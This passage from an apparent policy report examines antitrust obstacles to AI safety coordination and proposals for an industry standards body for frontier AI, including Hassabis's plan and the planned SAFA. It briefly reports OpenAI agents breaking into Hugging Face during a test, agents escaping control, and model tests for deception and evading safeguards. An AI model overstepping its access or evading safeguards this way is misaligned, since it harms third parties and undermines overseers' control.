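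Competition law doesn't permit arbitrary discipline. The International Skating Union threatened skaters with bans of up to a lifetime for competing in events it had not authorized. In 2023 the Court of Justice found this unlawful, partly because the union had no transparent and objective criteria for authorizing events.

A good purpose doesn't exempt everything consortium members agree to from competition law either. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology for cleaning exhaust fumes. They were allowed to cooperate on the technology, but they broke competition law by agreeing not to clean the fumes better than was legally required.

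### What AI companies could agree to

AI companies take the least legal risk when they warn one another about attacks and flaws. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that such information includes threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or business plans. The Forum's information-sharing agreement mostly covers this kind of technical information.

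Agreeing on common safety tests is somewhat riskier. Courts usually judge joint standards under the rule of reason, and a shared test could help customers compare models. But the biggest developers could choose a test that only they can afford, or set the passing score just below their own scores. Another precaution, suggested by the exhaust case, is to agree on a minimum and leave every company free to exceed it.

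A joint refusal to deal with a developer that failed the tests would be much riskier legally. The Bangladesh Accord is an imperfect precedent, because the brands cut off their suppliers, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be cutting off a company whose models compete with their own. If the developer couldn't get enough computing power elsewhere, the providers would control something it needed to compete, and *Northwest* would allow a court to condemn the boycott automatically. Each provider would take less legal risk by writing its own safety conditions into its contracts and enforcing them alone.

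An agreement to slow AI development carries the most legal risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside every developer, Amodei (2026) also called for companies in democratic countries to set joint limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". A court could see such limits as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic *per se* violation.

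*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to explain how the companies' legal risk depends on the scheme's design. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers pause similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause, a court may treat it as a restriction on output. Having each company contract separately with the same auditor is an intermediate option that is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work.

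Felstead's most important observation is that commitment, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause work, but would also prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. A lawyer designing the pause would therefore want to leave out the features an engineer would want to include.

Other lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies created the problem by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would defend it as an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit on competition that a legitimate joint project needs.

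A court may have to choose between these views. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal pact to slow development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their evidence includes the other executives' public replies agreeing with Amodei's essay. The case looks weak if that is most of the evidence, since endorsing an idea online doesn't commit a company to carrying it out. But the suit was still pending in November, when a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from what appears to be the same case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

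### Obstacle or excuse?

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill, also contains an antitrust exemption. Its definitions cover threats such as stealing model weights or copying a model by systematically querying it, so it probably wouldn't protect an agreement to slow down.

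People who consider antitrust law a real obstacle point out that a company can't easily find out in advance what is legal. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a plan, but Just Security notes that getting one often takes months. The letter also doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

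Officials have been unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for one alongside new regulations, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

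The critics also argue that companies don't need a waiver for most safety work. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or quicker review letters. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

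Antitrust law explains well why no AI body has a binding rule about pausing, and fairly well why none organizes boycotts. It doesn't explain why the Forum has no outside inspections, or why it doesn't publish which members follow its recommended practices. A company that cites antitrust law as its reason for avoiding either should at least be able to show that it asked for a review letter.

Legislation would help a slowdown more than guidance would. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. Developers would then be obeying the law rather than an agreement with their competitors, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

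## Plans for an AI standards body with power over its members

If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, somebody would have to test their models and decide when one had reached that level. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new organization to test frontier models, modeled on FINRA. A similar plan was soon under review at the White House, but it stalled. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to set up a body without the government.

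### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to create a standards body under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of its money, because it would need to attract first-rate researchers and pay for enough computing power to test the largest models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The review would work like this:

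1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and the scores at which a model counts as frontier-class. Any organization with such a model becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The lab gives the body its new model up to 30 days before release. At first it does this voluntarily.
3. The body tests the model, with help from federal agencies and the US National Labs where national security is at stake. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, and can look for signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
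4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help write them at first, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

The last step would give the body far more power than the Frontier Model Forum has, because developers would have to pass a test to reach American customers. They can ignore the Forum without losing a sale. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. A slowdown would be easier to defend under antitrust law if Congress had authorized it and an agency supervised it than if the developers had arranged it themselves.

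The essay is vague about details that would determine whether such a body could punish anyone. Hassabis doesn't specify how many board seats would go to people from outside the industry, which agency would be in charge, or who would rule that a model had failed. The body would only encourage labs to maintain strong cybersecurity and vet key staff, so a lab that neglected either would not be breaking a rule. The 30 days are also a maximum, so on a literal reading, a developer that handed over its model the day before release would have taken part.

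A review before release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which such a review might not have covered. Amodei went further in a November 30 essay, saying developers should assess the risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That would cover OpenAI's test, but the body would need far more staff to follow a developer's work all year.

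### From a federal plan to a private one

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, relays this report and discusses a body that would answer to the SEC. Few other details are public. The SEC has supervised private regulators since 1934 and knows how to review their rules and penalties, but it has no special knowledge of AI models. It would probably have to borrow experts from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests some models.

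Two sources give different explanations for why the government's effort stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both may be true, since opposition from two such powerful executives could have weakened support for the order. After the effort stalled, the White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

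On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15 and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. But SAFA's name and planned functions come from unnamed people, and Stan's outlet had not verified them.

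According to 李, SAFA would do four things:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify auditors and audit firms.

Defining developers' existing promises more precisely could be the most useful of these. Each developer now interprets its own framework, so an auditor often can't say that a company has broken it. A shared interpretation would give auditors a standard to check against. Certification would also give SAFA a sanction against careless auditors, but not against developers.

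The companies have not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some people in the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to examine increasingly complex models and want to add to its tests, but nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

The working group has also discussed possible leaders for SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list. METR assesses OpenAI's models, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These ties need not rule them out, since few people know more about testing AI, but it will probably be hard to find experts who have never worked with the companies.

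By early December 2026, the companies had announced no charter, board, chief executive or list of members. The table compares the three plans.

| | Hassabis's proposal | Treasury-backed plan | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any developer whose model reaches the benchmark scores | Not public | Undecided; three companies are planning it |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Not public; industry, if it follows FINRA | Not public |
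| Access to models | Up to 30 days before release | Not public | Undecided, including whether it tests models at all |
| Who decides on a breach | Undecided | Not public | Undecided |
| Heaviest sanction | None at first; later, keeping a model out of the US market | Not public | Undecided |
| Public backstop | Federal oversight by an unnamed agency | The SEC | None planned |

### What a 30-day delay is worth

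The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of how strong the missing sanctions would have to be. As an invented example, suppose a developer has revenue of $60 billion a year, or $5 billion a month, and a new model would raise that by 10 percent. A review that delays the model by the full 30 days would cost the developer $500 million in revenue, assuming it had no other reason to wait and its customers don't leave for a rival in the meantime.

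If the developer skips the review, the body will notice a new model on sale that nobody sent it. The chance of detection, *p*, is close to 1, so the penalty has to be at least $500 million. That is more than six times all the fines and disgorgement that FINRA imposed in 2025. A voluntary body couldn't collect such a fine unless membership was worth that much to the developer, and it is hard to think of anything SAFA could offer that would be worth that much.

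The arithmetic changes if the law requires a model to pass the body's review before it goes on sale in the United States. Suppose half the developer's revenue is American, so the new model would bring in an extra $250 million a month there. If the developer accepts the month-long review and passes, it loses $250 million. Refusing costs more, because the developer loses that amount every month until it gives in, so the body doesn't need to fine anyone.

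Cheating within the review is harder to deter. A developer could submit a safer version of the model than the one it plans to sell, or withhold a worrying test result. If this avoided a month of repairs, the developer would again save $500 million, but the body might have only a 10 percent chance of finding out. The penalty would have to be $5 billion, a month's revenue. If the body had enough access to raise that chance to 50 percent, a $1 billion penalty would be enough.

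Anthropic recently accepted a delay longer than 30 days. UA.News reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Amodei announced this 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, so a frontier developer can accept such a delay even when it has new shareholders. But Anthropic chose the timing itself and had just raised $81.3 billion. A company might also find it much harder to hold back a finished model while a competitor launched than to postpone training one.

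The cost of waiting depends on whether competitors wait too. If the whole industry has a 30-day review, no developer can overtake another by skipping it. If only three companies have one, each risks losing customers to a developer that doesn't, and *c* could be well above $500 million.

### Developers that stay out

李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, although its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA could not make Meta accept those standards, however. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

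SAFA could still test Meta's models after release, like anyone else, and publish the results. A bad result might worry Meta's customers. But Meta would object that its rivals paid for the test. After the *Hydrolevel* case, SAFA would also need to be sure that none of the rivals' employees had influenced the result.

Hassabis would include frontier models from any country, whether closed or open. The government could enforce this on a foreign company that sells access to its model by barring it from doing business with Americans. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are much harder to control. A ban after release can't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and a foreign developer that earns nothing in the United States has little reason to submit its model beforehand. The law could forbid American companies to host the model or build it into their products, but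 individuals could still run it on their own computers.

Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry "significant prestige", so a young company might want it while the review is voluntary. Once the title brings a compulsory delay, a developer has a reason to keep its model's scores just below the threshold on the benchmarks that decide who is covered. However, the threshold would exempt most startups and universities, which partly answers the charge that the big companies want to burden smaller ones.

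Aidan Gomez of Cohere made that charge most bluntly in September, when he accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He also wrote that nobody disputes the need for guardrails, only who writes them and whose interests they protect. In November his company signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and six governments. The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, follow common technical standards and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

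It seems a developer that won't take rules from three American competitors may accept similar ones from a wider group. But BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises, which may have made them easier to sign. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect America's allies to have the same doubts about SROs as Cohere has about its rivals. They think the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan will be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body decide what counts as safe.

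### A body with three members

A small body has some advantages. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can study one another's models as soon as they come out, and they would probably notice if a competitor had skipped a test they had all promised to run. Each company also accounts for a large share of the industry's reputation, as Dow and DuPont do in chemicals, so it benefits from improving that reputation even if it pays for much of the work. A chief executive would also find it harder to hide noncompliance among three members than among 180.

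But competitors see much less of what happens inside a company. A rival that tried OpenAI's models on release day would not have learned how often the company had lost control of agents during testing.

Punishing members is the harder part. If the members voted on a breach by OpenAI, its closest competitors, Google and Anthropic, would decide the case. They might convict it to win its customers, or acquit it because they expected the same leniency when they were accused. A court would therefore be suspicious of a conviction, and the public would be suspicious of an acquittal. Independent board members could decide instead, but they would still have to consider the income lost by expelling a member. If SAFA's three members paid equal shares, expelling one would remove a third of its budget. FINRA has so many members that expelling a few hardly affects its income.

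Expelling a leading developer would also hurt SAFA's claim to set the standard for frontier AI. The developer would know this, so it could threaten to leave whenever the board considered a penalty. The threat might work even if the developer never made it openly.

It would help if the companies paid several years' fees in advance into a fund they can't withdraw from. The Forum already asks its members to support its safety work for at least three years, although a promise to pay is weaker than money already paid. SAFA could also penalize part of a company instead of the whole, for example by withholding approval from one model or barring a manager who signed a false safety report from signing another. FINRA bars far more people than firms. A member could still quit in protest, since only a legal duty to belong can prevent that.

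### Who pays, and how many bodies

Hassabis wants one body to write the tests and run them, mostly with the companies' money. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate the work into three parts, each with its own structure and finances:

- **Safety specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for them.
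- **Infrastructure** is the shared equipment and software for testing. Companies could pay for this through an engineering body such as MLCommons, and every evaluator could use it.
- **Evaluation** is the testing of particular models.

They reason that a company that pays for a standard can influence it, as bond issuers influenced the rating agencies. The split uses the industry's money where it does the least harm, since a developer gains little by paying for a computer cluster that all the evaluators share. The split also looks affordable, because writing a definition costs much less than testing a large model.

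However, neutral funding is hard to find. The obvious source is Congress, but an administration that disliked a standard could try to cut the funding. A foundation might have ties to AI companies or their investors. Separate funding also doesn't keep industry employees out of the standards body, and companies employ many of the world's experts on frontier models. The SEC found that market makers dominated the NASD's committees, and they could have done so regardless of who funded the NASD.

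FINRA's own answer is to have more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board gradually gives less weight to the public's priorities. For example, a public member might hope to work for an AI developer the following year.

They also point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset. A body testing frontier models would soon produce such information, and because it had access to every lab's unreleased models, foreign spies would target it. Secrecy would also make penalties harder to impose fairly. If the body delayed a model because it could help someone build a weapon, it might be unable to publish the evidence or even show all of it to the developer's lawyers. The New York Stock Exchange lost to Harold Silver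 in court because it wouldn't say what he had done. An AI body would need a judge or an agency with security clearance to review the evidence on the public's behalf.

Frazier doubts that Congress can copy FINRA and instead proposes several specialized bodies under existing agencies. This suits dangers that an agency already understands. Experts on biological weapons, for example, could supervise biological tests. Having several bodies also means that if the industry gained control of one, it would corrupt only part of the system. But loss of control over an AI system doesn't clearly belong to any existing agency. Splitting the work would also spread scarce experts thinly, and a developer might have to satisfy several bodies before each release. The case for a single body is stronger while so few people can do the testing.

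Hoefer wants federal review of serious sanctions and an expiry date for the whole arrangement. The expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the body after some years, which is sensible for a technology that changes this fast. It would also give developers a reason to make the body work if stricter regulation were set to follow, but if nothing were, a developer that dislikes the body could just wait for its authority to run out.

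### Will voluntary rules become law?

Hassabis wants developers to share their models voluntarily until the tests have been shown to work, and SAFA would also begin as a voluntary body. Starting this way makes sense because the tests are still poor, and a law that required them now could block a safe model or give a dangerous one an official certificate. Companies can also act sooner than Congress.

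At least two of the companies planning SAFA say they want a law as well. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that in September he also backed two bipartisan efforts in Congress and told reporters he would take "whatever we can get through". Amodei's November essay says that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law."

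These statements make it somewhat harder for either company to oppose all legislation, because doing so would be embarrassing. But they don't commit either company to supporting any particular bill, and Anthropic reportedly objected to parts of the Senate's.

The voluntary body may remove the pressure for a law, as Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts. Officials can say they are waiting for the industry, since the White House told the companies to agree among themselves first, and the companies can say they are waiting for Congress. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organization in response to public concern, and that this may not solve the problem.

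The precedent from brokerage is discouraging, because Congress let firms operate without joining a self-regulator until 1983, 44 years after the NASD began. AI companies probably won't get that long, because states have already passed laws. Tam notes in *United States* that several federal bills would require audits or evaluations but none has become law. California's law on safety frameworks has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

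The Illinois audits could give SAFA some power without any federal law. If the state accepted auditors that SAFA had certified, developers and auditors would both have to take SAFA's certificates seriously. Illinois would have to keep the right to reject those auditors, because otherwise the developers would choose their own inspectors through a body they control.

Hassabis writes that compulsory testing at the federal level "could quickly follow" once the tests are effective and robust, but nobody has the job of deciding when they are. A developer that prefers voluntary testing can always argue for delay by pointing to some flaw in the tests, and the flaw will usually be real. Congress could prevent this by setting a date on which testing becomes compulsory unless a federal agency finds that the tests don't work. Developers would then have a reason to help fix the tests before that date.
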